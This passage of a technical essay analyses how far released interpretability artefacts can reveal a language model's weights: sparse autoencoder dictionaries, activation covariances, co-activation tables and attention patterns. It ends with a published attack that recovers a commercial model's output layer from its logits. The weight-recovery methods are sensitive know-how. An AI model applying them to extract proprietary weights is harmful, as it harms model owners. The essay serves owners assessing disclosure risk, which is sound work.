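For example, let three tokens have the embeddings (3, 0), (0, 2) and (−1, −1). A ReLU latent with encoder vector $w = (2, 0)$, bias $b = -3$ and decoder direction $u = (1, 0)$ fires only on the first token, with strength 3. Anyone with the dictionary can calculate this strength as $b / (1 - w\cdot u) = -3 / (1 - 2) = 3$ and recover the embedding (3, 0) without running the model. The formula fails when $w\cdot u = 1$ and $b = 0$. A JumpReLU latent can meet both conditions, because its threshold can stop it from firing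 on other tokens even when the bias is zero.

The recovered rows would be in no particular order, because the numbers don't link latents to words. Published descriptions of latents could provide that link. For example, Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing dictionaries, lists the tokens on which each latent fires most strongly.

In Gemma 2 9B, the embedding table has 918 million weights, a tenth of the model, and a dictionary with 262,144 latents would have enough to give each of the table's 256,128 rows its own. All three sites in Gemma Scope 2 come after at least part of the first layer, so that suite has no dictionary at the embedding output.

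GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token embedding. A dictionary can represent the sum with one latent for the token and another for the position, but the split between them is not identifiable, because adding the same vector to every token embedding and subtracting it from every position vector leaves all the activations unchanged.

An autoencoder with fewer latents than tokens has to find components that tokens share. *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (2023) applied sparse coding, a related method that also writes vectors as sums of a few directions, to the embedding tables of several models. With eight times as many directions as an embedding has entries, it explained over 90% of the variance. For GPT-2 Small, that would be 6,144 directions for about 50,000 tokens. Such a dictionary reveals a good deal about the table as a whole, but rebuilding one row also requires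 knowing which directions to combine and how strongly.

Trained autoencoders seem to store far less than the full table. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched public dictionaries for latents that respond to a single word, in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* The dictionaries for GPT-2 Small have 24,576 latents per layer, about half the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The researchers found 364 single-word latents across all twelve layers, 91% of them in layer 0, where attention has not yet mixed in other tokens. Their criteria excluded word fragments, which someone copying the table would need just as much. Including fragments raises the count to 4,227, which is under a tenth of the vocabulary.

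The decoder directions also matched the embedding table only loosely. The average cosine similarity between a single-token latent's decoder direction and its token's embedding was 0.67, compared with 0.39 for other latents. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) At 0.67, the direction accounts for only about 45% of the embedding's squared length. The decoder bias may explain part of the shortfall, since it can absorb whatever all the embeddings have in common. Cho and colleagues found that the similarity falls with depth, as expected when each layer adds its own contribution.

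### Neuron output vectors

The output of an MLP is a sum over the set $S$ of neurons that are active on a token:

$$y = \sum_{i\in S} a_i\,v_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $v_i$ is its output vector. An autoencoder also represents $y$ as a sum of a few directions, so its decoder could in principle learn the $v_i$ themselves, up to length.

*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) gives conditions under which only one dictionary, up to the order and scaling of its directions, can reproduce the data using at most $k$ directions at a time. The main condition is that no two different combinations of at most $k$ directions give the same vector. This requires every set of $2k$ directions to be linearly independent, so $k$ can be at most half the number of entries in the activation. The data must also contain enough different combinations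 of the directions. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) extends the result to noisy data. It also gives a weaker guarantee for recovered dictionaries that have more columns than the original, which is the usual situation with autoencoders.

"Enough combinations" can mean a great many. The 2011 paper has a random procedure that guarantees a unique answer with probability $1-\beta$ from

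$$N = \frac{k+1}{\beta}\binom{m}{k}$$

samples, where $m$ is the number of directions. For 8,192 neurons with eight active at a time, 99% certainty takes about $4.5\times10^{29}$ samples. That number is sufficient but far from necessary. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) cites results in which roughly $r\log r$ samples are enough for $r$ directions, or about 74,000 for 8,192, as long as no more than about $\sqrt{r}$ are active at once. But those results rely on assumptions about how randomly the directions are used, and on there being no more directions than the activation has entries, which rules out most MLPs.

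The argument fails when neurons are correlated, even if few are active. If two neurons have output vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) and always fire together with equal strength, every output has the form $(t, t)$, and the dictionary will contain the single direction (0.71, 0.71), which is neither neuron's vector. A similar problem arises when the neurons usually fire together. If both fire on 90% of the tokens where either fires, adding a latent for the pair to the two for the individual neurons cuts the average number of active latents on those tokens from 1.9 to 1, so an autoencoder with spare latents will tend to learn it.

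Dense activity causes a different problem. Suppose that all the neurons are active on every token and that their strengths are independent, each following the same bell curve centred on zero. If $V$ is the matrix of output vectors, the distribution of outputs then depends only on $VV^\top$. For any rotation $Q$,

$$(VQ)(VQ)^\top = VV^\top$$

so $V$ and $VQ$ produce exactly the same statistics, and no amount of data could distinguish them. Sparse coding works because sparse strengths look nothing like a bell curve.

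Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, tested the favourable case. They trained a small language model on children's stories, with 256 entries in its stream and 8,192 neurons in each MLP, at most eight of which could be active on any token. They then trained an autoencoder on the outputs of one MLP, with 8,192 latents and eight active at a time. A copy of $W_{\text{out}}$ would therefore have been a perfect dictionary. For each neuron, they found the decoder direction closest to its output vector, and the average cosine similarity was 0.465. Using 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would give about 0.24. The autoencoder learned something about the output vectors but was far from recovering them. Changing the number of active latents or the type of autoencoder gave scores between 0.365 and 0.469.

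The reason for the poor result is unclear. Density is not the cause, since eight active neurons are few enough for 256 dimensions. The neurons could fire in correlated groups, and Korznikov and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder can reach a low error with directions that are geometrically convenient but are not the ones the model uses. The encoder may also be a bottleneck, because it chooses the active latents in one simple step, while sparse coding searches for the best combination for each vector. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) studies the resulting loss of accuracy. In its small synthetic experiments, autoencoders learned directions that overlapped much more than those from sparse coding.

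A transcoder did better on the same MLP. Its decoder directions had an average similarity of 0.709 with the output vectors, and it left 1% of the variation in the outputs unexplained, compared with 3.8% for the autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues point out that the transcoder's task is harder, because it has to predict the MLP's output from its input, while an autoencoder is given the output. But the transcoder is also trained on inputs paired with their outputs, which is information the autoencoder lacks. An owner worried about exposing $W_{\text{out}}$ should therefore be more careful about releasing a transcoder than a dictionary of MLP outputs.

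Ordinary MLPs are much less favourable than this one. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tried to approximate the MLP outputs of Gemma 3 4B by keeping only the most active neurons. The error was larger than the total variance of the outputs, so always guessing the average output would have been more accurate. The many weakly active neurons evidently matter to the output. Gated neurons also take both positive and negative values, while a latent's strength is never negative, so a full copy would need two latents per neuron, or 20,480 for one layer of this model. Dictionaries can still recover some neurons. In an MLP-output dictionary on one layer, 4.39% of latents resembled a single neuron's output vector.

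### Features of the activations or of the model

Critics of sparse autoencoders argue that decomposing one layer's activations in isolation will find features of the activations (patterns that summarise the data at that point) rather than features of the model (the parts its computations use). Braun and colleagues developed end-to-end training partly because they shared the concern that ordinary autoencoders may learn more about the dataset than about the network's computation.

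In the simplest case, structure in the dictionary comes from the data. Suppose a model receives two numbers that, plotted as a point, always lie on a complicated curve, but it treats them as unrelated. An autoencoder may well devote hundreds of latents to small segments of the curve, even though the model makes no use of it. Because those latents mostly describe the data, they can mislead someone trying to interpret the model, but they should reassure an owner worried about disclosure.

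A second example has four objects: a blue square, a red square, a blue circle and a red circle. The model represents each as a colour direction plus a shape direction, and later layers read colour and shape separately. An autoencoder with four latents could learn blue, red, square and circle, with two active for each object, or it could learn one latent per object, with one active at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the second option, so the dictionary will contain "blue square" where the model uses "blue" and "square". The penalty favours separate features instead when three features from one large set and three from another are active together, because representing them as pairs would take nine active latents rather than six. In both cases, what the later layers read has no effect on which option the penalty favours.

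This matters mainly for interpretation. The four combined directions rebuild the activations just as well as the separate ones, and subtracting "red square" from "blue square" gives the same vector as subtracting "red" from "blue". It affects disclosure only if the separate parts are weights. If "blue" and "square" were the output vectors of two neurons, the dictionary would contain their sum. An attacker would still have to split it, and the split would be ambiguous in the same way as the split between GPT-2's embeddings and position vectors.

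The third example concerns a small MLP that computes $x^2$. It has one input, ten ReLU neurons and one output, and it approximates the square with a weighted sum of the neurons:

$$x^2 \approx w_{\text{out}}\cdot a(x)$$

The ten activations form a vector $a(x)$, and only its component along $w_{\text{out}}$ affects the output. An autoencoder trained on $a(x)$ gets no information about $w_{\text{out}}$. It will find directions that describe how the ten neurons vary together as $x$ changes, and probably none of them will be $w_{\text{out}}$. In a large MLP that computes thousands of such functions with overlapping sets of neurons, the directions that affect the outputs would be even harder to find.

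This example matters for disclosure because the missing direction is a row of weights. Like the later layers discussed earlier, $w_{\text{out}}$ acts after the activations, so they do not depend on it. But the gradient of the output with respect to $a$ is exactly $w_{\text{out}}$ for every input, so an evaluator who could export gradients along with a dictionary would have the weights that the dictionary lacks.

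Two reasonable replies to the argument concern interpretation and don't affect how many weights can be recovered from a dictionary file. The first is that a dictionary can be useful without matching the model's own way of dividing things up. If the features "red square" and "red circle" cover every red thing, someone can add up their effects to learn what redness does. Critics answer that the raw neurons also contain everything in some form, and that finding the right division is the whole task. The second reply is that weights have no meaning without data. The same classifier weights could be harmless or dangerous depending on what the two classes are, so researchers have to look at activations at some stage.

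The most important reply for disclosure is that researchers can get the missing information from the later layers. They can switch a latent off and measure how the model's predictions change, as Cho and colleagues did for single-token latents. In 178 of the 208 combinations of dictionary and layer that they tested, removing a latent significantly lowered the model's score for its token. Researchers can also train the dictionary end to end, or use transcoders. None of these methods fully solves the problem. An MLP that merely rotates its input would carry the unused curve from the first example through to its output, and a transcoder would learn the segments on both sides. The critics also regard the reply as a concession, since it accepts that one layer's activations are not enough. But the methods do partly work, because they use the weights that an ordinary dictionary leaves out. An owner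 who approved an ordinary dictionary because it reveals nothing new about the later layers would therefore need to reconsider before approving one trained end to end, or a table of each latent's effects on the output.

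## What activation statistics add

A published dictionary often comes with activation statistics, which describe how its latents behave on real text, such as how often each one fires and which ones fire together. These statistics can reveal more about the weights than the dictionary does. Some of them restore the link between inputs and outputs that a dictionary lacks.

The clearest case is a linear map $y = Wx$, where $x$ is the activation at one point in the network, $y$ the activation at a later point, and $W$ the matrix of weights between them. To keep the counting simple, let $x$ and $y$ both have $d$ entries.

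### From firing frequencies to paired activations

Firing frequencies mostly reflect the text. If about 2% of the tokens are French, a latent for French words fires on about 2% of tokens, whatever $W$ is. Average strengths add a little more, because together with the dictionary they give the average activation at each point, apart from reconstruction error. The average input $\bar x$ and average output $\bar y$ satisfy $\bar y = W\bar x$, which gives one equation for each row of $W$. A row with 3,584 unknown weights therefore still has 3,583 degrees of freedom.

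The covariance matrix of a layer, $\Sigma_x$ for the inputs and $\Sigma_y$ for the outputs, records how each entry of the activation varies with each other entry of the same activation. The two matrices satisfy

$$\Sigma_y = W\,\Sigma_x\,W^\top$$

If $W$ and $\Sigma_x$ are invertible, the solutions are exactly the matrices

$$W = \Sigma_y^{1/2}\,Q\,\Sigma_x^{-1/2}$$

where $Q$ can be any rotation or reflection. So the covariances leave $W$ known up to a rotation. At a width of 3,584, $W$ has 12.8 million weights, and the rotation accounts for 6.4 million free numbers, just under half. It may still affect every single weight.

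The output covariance also fixes the column space of $W$, the set of outputs that $W$ can produce. This matters when the space is small. An attention head with value vectors of 128 entries can write in only 128 dimensions of the stream, and the covariance of its outputs shows which ones. (Attacks that recover a model's output layer from its token scores start from the same fact.)

Covariance equations can also be solved in the other direction, from weights to data. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to adapt an image classifier to photographs with missing colour values, without showing it any photographs. The classifier's first normalization layer stored the variance of each of 96 filters' outputs. GPT-6 Astra also had the filter weights, so each variance gave it one linear equation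 in the covariance of the training images' colour values. It solved the 96 equations, used the solution to estimate the missing colours, and passed 49 of 50 such tasks.

The cross-covariance $\Sigma_{yx}$ records how each entry of the output varies with each entry of the input. For a linear map it equals $W\Sigma_x$, so

$$W = \Sigma_{yx}\,\Sigma_x^{-1}$$

This is ordinary linear regression, and it removes the rotation. If the inputs don't vary in every direction, $\Sigma_x$ has no inverse, but a pseudo-inverse still gives $W$ on the directions in which they do vary. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) proves the corresponding result for single neurons. When all inputs lie in a subspace, the data determines only the projection of a neuron's weights onto that subspace.

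The two matrices in this formula contain about 19 million distinct numbers at a width of 3,584. The million-latent dictionary for Gemma 2 9B, which has the same width, contains about 390 times as many but doesn't determine any such map by itself.

Once the averages have determined a linear map, the raw activation pairs ($x$ and $y$ for each token) add no information about it. They are useful when the layer is nonlinear, because an attacker can fit any formula to them and choose which tokens to use.

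### The same covariance from two different maps

Take inputs with two entries that are uncorrelated and have variance 1, so that $\Sigma_x$ is the identity matrix. The first map doubles the first entry. The second makes a quarter turn and then does the same:

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=W_1\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&-2\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

For the input (1, 0), $W_1$ gives (2, 0) and $W_2$ gives (0, 1). The maps are quite different, but their output covariances are the same:

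$$W_1W_1^\top = W_2W_2^\top=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

In both cases the first output entry has variance 4, the second has variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated. If the inputs follow a symmetric bell curve, no sample of outputs could distinguish the two maps, just as with densely active neurons. With $\Sigma_x$ equal to the identity, each cross-covariance equals the map itself, so the cross-covariances differ.

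### Building the matrices from latents

An attacker may have latent statistics instead of activation statistics. Let $f$ be the latent strengths at the input and $g$ those at the output, with decoder matrices $D_x$ and $D_y$. The reconstructions are $\hat x = D_x f + b_x$ and $\hat y = D_y g + b_y$, so their covariances follow directly:

$$\Sigma_{\hat x} = D_x\,C_{ff}\,D_x^\top,\qquad \Sigma_{\hat y\hat x} = D_y\,C_{gf}\,D_x^\top$$

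$C_{ff}$ is the covariance of the input latents with one another, and $C_{gf}$ is the covariance of the output latents with the input latents. Anyone who has both dictionaries and these two matrices can run the regression without the activations themselves.

Co-activation counts, which record only how often two latents fire together, are a rougher substitute for covariances. If each latent has roughly the same strength whenever it fires, multiplying the joint firing frequency by the two typical strengths gives the average product of their activations, and subtracting the product of their average activations gives the covariance. In the two-dimensional example, counts alone are enough to distinguish $W_1$ from $W_2$, because an input latent for the direction (1, 0) fires together with an output latent for (1, 0) under $W_1$ and with one for (0, 1) under $W_2$.

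It therefore matters a great deal whether a co-activation table covers one dictionary or two. A table for one dictionary gives the covariance within a layer, which we could already approximate from firing frequencies and strengths by assuming that the latents vary independently. No such assumption can supply the link between layers, which requires a table that pairs latents at two points, or the data to build one.

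### Rare directions and reconstruction error

Regression estimates some parts of $W$ much better than others. Suppose the recorded outputs contain random noise with standard deviation $\tau$, and the inputs have variance $\lambda$ in some direction. With $N$ tokens, the typical error in a weight along that direction is

$$\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{N\lambda}}$$

With noise of 0.1 and 10,000 tokens, the error in the estimated weight is 0.001 where the variance is 1. Where the variance is 0.0001, the error is 0.1, which could easily be larger than the weight. Reducing that error to 0.001 would take 100 million tokens.

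*Recovering Sparse Neural Connectivity from Partial Measurements* (Simeon, 2026) uses the same regression formula to estimate connections in simulated brain circuits of 8 to 30 neurons, with the network's state at one moment as $x$ and its next state as $y$. In 12-neuron networks with most neurons recorded and no outside stimulation, the error was above 4, on a scale where guessing gives about 0.54, because the network's own rhythm left some directions without any variation. Moderate random stimulation reduced the error to about 0.03. Surprisingly, recovery was better for networks with a tanh nonlinearity than for linear ones, although the formula is exact only for linear networks. Tanh kept the activity bounded, so the largest variance was about 19 times the smallest, compared with 700 times in the linear networks.

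Noise in the inputs causes a bias that more data doesn't remove. If it is independent of the signal and has variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the regression gives

$$\hat W = W\,\Sigma_x\,(\Sigma_x+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}$$

This multiplies the weights along a direction with variance $\lambda$ by $\lambda/(\lambda+\sigma^2)$. With $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, a direction with variance 1 keeps 99% of its weight, and one with variance 0.01 keeps half.

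The error of a sparse autoencoder is different, because it is the part of the activation that the dictionary left out. Writing $e = x-\hat x$ and $e' = y-\hat y$, the bias is

$$\hat W - W = \big(W\,\Sigma_{e\hat x}-\Sigma_{e'\hat x}\big)\,\Sigma_{\hat x}^{-1}$$

The first term is often small. If the decoder minimizes squared error, the reconstruction error is uncorrelated with every latent's strength, because otherwise changing that latent's direction would reduce the squared error further. The input dictionary can therefore leave out a lot of variance and still cause little bias in the directions it covers. An L1 penalty introduces bias by shrinking the strengths. If it made every input reconstruction 10% too small, the estimated weights would be about 11% too large.

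The second term is more of an obstacle to an attacker. The estimate omits anything that the output dictionary leaves out and the input reconstructions could have predicted. It has a separate gap in directions that the input dictionary never uses, because the regression has no data there.

### Matching directions between two dictionaries

An attacker with two dictionaries and no joint statistics could try to pair up their directions. If $W$ turns an input direction $u_i$ into a multiple of an output direction $v_i$, then

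$$W u_i = c_i\,v_i$$

for some unknown $c_i$. Given $d$ such pairs, each $c_i$ could still be anything. One more pair ties them together. Assume that $W$ is invertible and that the input directions are in general position, meaning that any $d$ of them are linearly independent. The extra directions can then be written in terms of the first $d$:

$$u_{d+1}=\sum_i a_i u_i,\qquad v_{d+1}=\sum_i b_i v_i$$

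Applying $W$ to the first equation and comparing it with the second gives

$$c_i = c_{d+1}\,\frac{b_i}{a_i}$$

So $d+1$ correctly matched pairs fix the map up to an overall scale. For $W_1$ from the earlier example, the pairs (1, 0) → (1, 0) and (0, 1) → (0, 1) are consistent with any diagonal matrix. Adding (1, 1) → (2, 1) shows that the first diagonal entry is twice the second.

At a width of 3,584, this takes 3,585 pairs, and even a narrow dictionary has 16,384 directions. The missing order is also only about 206,000 bits by the formula for $\log_2(M!)$ given earlier, which is small next to 12.8 million weights. The hard part is finding correct pairs. $W$ may turn one input latent into a mixture of several output latents, and then that input latent has no correct partner. The partners that do exist are only approximate, and the errors carry over into every $c_i$.

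Statisticians study a related problem called shuffled linear regression, where the inputs and outputs are known but their pairing is not. *Linear Regression with an Unknown Permutation* (2016) shows that computing the maximum likelihood estimate is hard in the worst case. *Sharp Information-Theoretic Thresholds for Shuffled Linear Regression* (Lufkin, Wu and Xu, 2024) considers outputs that are single numbers. To recover the order of $N$ pairs exactly, the signal must exceed the noise by a factor of about $N^4$, while recovering almost all of it takes a factor of about $N^2$. For 1,000 pairs, those factors are about a trillion and a million.

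These results shouldn't reassure an owner much, because vectors with thousands of entries are much harder to confuse with one another than single numbers are. *Optimal Estimator for Linear Regression with Shuffled Labels* (2023) allows outputs with several entries and gives a one-step method that comes close to the statistical limit. The time needed to recover the order grows with the cube of the number of pairs, which is manageable for 16,384 pairs. Unlike in shuffled regression, though, the lengths of the decoder directions are unknown, which complicates the problem.

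*Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) matches latents in neighbouring layers using only the autoencoders' parameters, and finds that matching gets harder when more than 100 latents are active. Another weakness of matching by similarity is that the easiest pairs to match are those the layer left almost unchanged. If every matched pair had $v_i = u_i$, the recovered map would just be a multiple of the identity, which the residual connection already provides.

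Activation statistics make it far easier to match latents between two dictionaries, because corresponding latents fire on the same tokens. Even public lists of the tokens on which each latent fires most strongly could help. A full table of joint activation strengths makes matching unnecessary, because the regression works without it.

### Residual connections, MLPs and normalization

A layer adds its result to the stream, so the stream after it is $h' = h + F(h)$. Removing the residual connection from the statistics takes one subtraction:

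$$\Sigma_{F h}=\Sigma_{h'h}-\Sigma_h$$

This does no harm when the statistics are exact, but it can ruin the estimate when they come from reconstructions. Suppose the layer's contribution has 5% of the stream's variance and the dictionary misses 10% of the stream's variance. The missing part then has twice the variance of the contribution the attacker is looking for. A dictionary trained directly on the layer's output avoids the problem.

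MLPs are nonlinear, so regression returns only their best linear approximation. For bell-curve inputs, a result called the Stein–Price identity, which Simeon also uses, gives the exact form. Regressing a neuron's activation $\sigma(w\cdot h)$ on $h$ gives $w$ multiplied by the average slope of $\sigma$. For a whole MLP without a gate, the result is

$$W_{\text{out}}\,S\,W_{\text{in}}$$

where $S$ is a diagonal matrix of average slopes. The order of the neurons disappears in this product, and so do the individual matrices. In Gemma 2 9B, whose MLPs have gates, the linear approximation of one MLP has 12.8 million numbers, a twelfth of that MLP's 154 million weights. A gate makes the problem worse. The regression for a single gated neuron returns a mixture of its row of $W_{\text{in}}$ and its row of $W_{\text{gate}}$, with proportions that depend on the data.

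Statistics from inside the MLP reveal far more about its weights. The MLP's output is exactly linear in the neuron activations, so the covariance of the activations and their cross-covariance with the output determine $W_{\text{out}}$ on the activations' support. The values before the nonlinearity are exactly linear in the MLP's input, so the same calculation determines $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{gate}}$.

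Higher-order averages over a network's inputs and outputs can reveal some information about its weights. Fornasier, Klock and Rauchensteiner (2019), in *Robust and Resource Efficient Identification of Two Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, explain that the first derivatives of a network with one hidden layer reveal only the space that its neurons' weight vectors span. The second derivatives are sums of terms $a_i a_i^\top$, one for each neuron's weight vector $a_i$, and an algorithm can separate these terms. If the distribution of the inputs is known, averages over ordinary samples can replace the derivatives. In a network with two hidden layers, the second layer's weights at first appear mixed with the first layer's. The method assumes that the first layer has as many neurons as inputs, but a transformer's MLP has more neurons than inputs.

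Raw pairs can reveal even more. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres, 2023) gives conditions under which a ReLU network's behaviour on a region of inputs determines all of its weights, up to the order of the neurons and positive rescaling. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, and the boundary between two pieces is where some neuron switches on. The position and angle of the boundary reveal that neuron's weights. An attacker with activations from text has only scattered points, and would have to locate thousands of boundaries from the points near them.

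Each layer usually applies RMSNorm before its attention and its MLP, and this step also multiplies each entry by a learned gain. A single pair of activations from before and after this step reveals every gain whose activation entry isn't zero. If the attacker sees the next matrix's output but not RMSNorm's, they can identify only the product of gain and weight, because a gain of 2 with a weight of 3 has the same effect as a gain of 3 with a weight of 2.

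Normalization also limits the rotation of the whole residual stream that Elhage and colleagues describe. *ARO* (2026) notes that RMSNorm without gains allows any rotation. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) keeps the gains separate, which allows only reorderings and sign flips. An owner could rotate everything before release, but weights recovered in the rotated coordinates would run just as well.

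### Attention and its products

In an attention layer, the output for one token also depends on earlier tokens. Regressing the output on only the same token's stream vector therefore mixes that token's effect with the effects of any earlier tokens correlated with it.

The attention patterns, which are the shares that each token gives to the others, solve this. With the patterns and the stream vectors, an attacker can compute the weighted average of the stream that each head reads. The head's output is that average multiplied by $W_O W_V$, so regression gives the product. The patterns also reveal the scores. If token $t$ gives shares $\alpha_{ts}$ and $\alpha_{tr}$ to two other tokens, then, without position encodings,

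$$\ln\frac{\alpha_{ts}}{\alpha_{tr}} = x_t^\top M\,(x_s-x_r)$$

where $M$ is $W_Q^\top W_K$ divided by a fixed scaling constant. Each such ratio is a linear equation in $M$.

Releasing these quantities cannot reveal the two factors of $W_OW_V$ separately, because a rotation of the value vectors cancels against the opposite rotation in $W_O$. Queries and keys have less freedom in most current models, which rotate them by angles that depend on the token's position (rotary embeddings). *GaugeQuant* (2026) shows that a hidden rotation must then act separately on pairs of entries, which reduces the freedom from 8,128 numbers to 64 angles for a head with 128 entries. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that multiplying a head's queries by a constant and dividing its keys by the same constant also changes nothing, even with rotary embeddings. If a group of query heads shares one key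 matrix, as in some models, the whole group must use the same constant (*Same Function, Different Trajectory*, 2026). This ambiguity doesn't protect a model's owner, because every one of these choices of factors gives a working copy.

Outputs alone can in principle determine the products too, but they may do so very weakly. *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (Konda, 2026) studies stacks of single-head attention without MLPs or residual connections. Under mild conditions, the outputs determine each layer's scores, written in the coordinates of the original input, and the combined value map of all the layers. But each layer averages the tokens together, so the tokens become more alike in later layers. When the outputs are expanded in powers of the input, the last layer's scores first appear at degree 3 with one layer, 7 with two, 19 with three and 55 with four.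 For inputs of size 0.1, a degree-55 term is around $10^{-55}$ before multiplying by its coefficient. If some layer makes all the tokens identical, the scores after it have no effect. Activations from each layer avoid the problem except in that case, because the attacker can solve for one layer at a time.

### How many inputs are enough

*Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) counts the inputs, called probes, needed to identify a network. It compares the number needed when an observer sees only the network's final outputs with the number needed when the observer also sees the activations of every hidden layer.

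Outputs alone on almost any $2q+1$ probes are enough to tell whether two networks of the same design, with $q$ parameters each, compute the same function everywhere. This holds as long as the networks are analytic, which roughly means perfectly smooth. Networks that agree on all the probes may still have weights that differ by a symmetry. The bound is nearly tight, since for networks with sine activations, Sarangi and colleagues construct sets of $2q-2$ probes that fail, even after small changes.

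With hidden activations, the number of probes only has to exceed the width of the widest layer. This requires an activation function that is analytic, isn't a polynomial and never gives the same value twice, such as tanh. The proof works like the regression above. The observer undoes the activation function and gets

$$\sigma^{-1}(x_i) = W_i\,x_{i-1}+b_i$$

Each neuron has one unknown weight for every entry of $x_{i-1}$, plus an unknown bias, and each probe gives one equation in these unknowns. For all but a negligible set of networks, solving the equations by least squares, one layer at a time, recovers the weights themselves. The order of the neurons is also known, because the observer can see each neuron. With one probe fewer, the recovery can fail.

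An MLP with 1,000 inputs, 4,000 hidden neurons and 1,000 outputs has 8,005,000 parameters. Using hidden activations instead of outputs alone reduces the number of probes sufficient for a guarantee from 16,010,001 to 4,001.

ReLU networks are an exception. For any finite set of probes, Sarangi and colleagues construct two different networks, each with three hidden neurons, that agree on every probe. The neurons form a narrow, tent-shaped function that is zero except in a gap between two probes. A finite set of probes therefore can't identify a ReLU network exactly. But with enough random probes, any network that agrees with the original on all of them is very likely to be close to it on average. The number of probes sufficient for this grows like $Lq\ln q$ when only outputs are observed, where $L$ is the number of layers, and like $q\ln q$ when hidden activations are observed too.

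For attention, as before, only the products of matrices are identifiable. A single-token probe makes every share equal to 1, which removes the scores and leaves a linear equation for the value–output product. Longer probes then give the scores through log-ratios of the shares. With $h$ heads per layer and hidden activations, $d(2h+1)+1$ suitably chosen probes are enough for a whole stack of attention layers.

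Sarangi and colleagues also tried to rebuild small networks by training a copy. In the hidden-activation condition, they fitted each layer separately. They used three targets:

- For a tanh network with two hidden layers of four neurons, hidden activations gave an essentially exact copy once there were enough probes. Outputs alone improved slowly and left a much larger error.
- The ReLU network had the same number of neurons, with weights chosen to produce a sawtooth with many corners. Training on outputs alone failed, while hidden activations gave an almost exact copy.
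- For two attention layers with four-entry inputs and two heads each, hidden activations gave an essentially exact copy from nine probes, fewer than the 21 in the theorem. Outputs alone needed about 31.

The targets are tiny, and the attempts that used outputs alone may have failed because of problems in training rather than because the outputs held too little information. The tanh network is analytic, so enough outputs determine its function.

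The theorems assume that the observer can choose probes from a continuous range, but users of a language model can only send tokens. The width bound also doesn't cover GELU and SiLU, the smooth activation functions common in language models, because they dip before they rise and so can give the same output for two different inputs. A weaker theorem in the same paper covers smooth networks of this kind. In that theorem, seeing the hidden activations lowers the number of probes from $2q+1$ to $q+q_{\max}+1$, where $q_{\max}$ is the number of parameters in the largest layer. The attention results leave out MLPs and normalization.

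### The least release that fixes each quantity

The table assumes exact statistics, but statistics built from reconstructions give approximate versions of the same quantities. Every entry that relies on regression determines a matrix only on the support.

| Quantity | Least release that fixes it | What stays free |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the residual stream | One decoder direction | Nothing |
| Column space of a linear map | Covariance of its outputs | The map itself; adding the input covariance leaves it known up to a rotation |
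| MLP input and gate matrices | Covariance of the MLP's inputs, and their cross-covariance with the neuron values before the nonlinearity | Nothing on the support |
| MLP output matrix | Covariance of the neuron activations, and their cross-covariance with the MLP's output | Output vectors of neurons that never fire |
| All MLP matrices, with only the layer's input and output visible | Raw paired activations, under conditions proved for ReLU networks without gates | Order and scale of the neurons |
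| Attention value–output product | Covariance of the averages that each head reads, and their cross-covariance with the head's output | The split between $W_V$ and $W_O$ |
| Attention query–key product | Stream vectors with the attention patterns | The split between $W_Q$ and $W_K$, which rotary embeddings narrow |
| Embedding table | One labelled activation per token at the embedding output | Tokens missing from the data, and the split from any learned position vectors |
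| Normalization gains | One pair of activations from before and after the normalization, with no zero entries | Nothing |

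## Experiments that recover weights from outputs and activations

Outsiders have recovered last-layer weights from commercial language models using only the models' outputs, but nobody has published a way to recover the weights of earlier layers in these models. Researchers who could feed their own vectors into one part of a network have recovered far more of that part's weights, though only in small or isolated networks.

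### The last layer of a commercial model

A language model's last step multiplies the final stream vector $g$ by the output table $U$:

$$z = U g$$

The entries of $z$, called logits, are the scores of the possible next tokens. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but $g$ has only $d$ entries, so every logit vector lies in the same $d$-dimensional subspace. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this to measure the width $d$ of models whose weights they could not see. They collected more than $d$ logit vectors into a matrix and computed its rank, the number of independent directions it contains. Rounding errors add a little variation in other directions, so they ordered the directions by how much the logits varied along them and counted those before the sharp drop.

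The same calculation gives the output table up to a change of basis:

$$\tilde U = U G$$

Here $G$ is an unknown invertible matrix with $d$ rows and $d$ columns. In LLaMA 7B, which has 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, $U$ has 131 million entries and $G$ has 16.8 million. Carlini and colleagues tested the attack on six open models:

| Model | True width | Width found | Error in the output table |
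|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 | 0.0004 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 | 0.0006 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 | 0.00003 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00004 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00008 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 | 0.00005 |

The error is the root-mean-square difference between the true table and the recovered one. A randomly initialized table would have an error of about 0.02. To compute these errors, the researchers used the true weights to choose the best $G$, which an attacker could not do. The small errors therefore show that the attack finds the right subspace, but an attacker couldn't determine individual weights.

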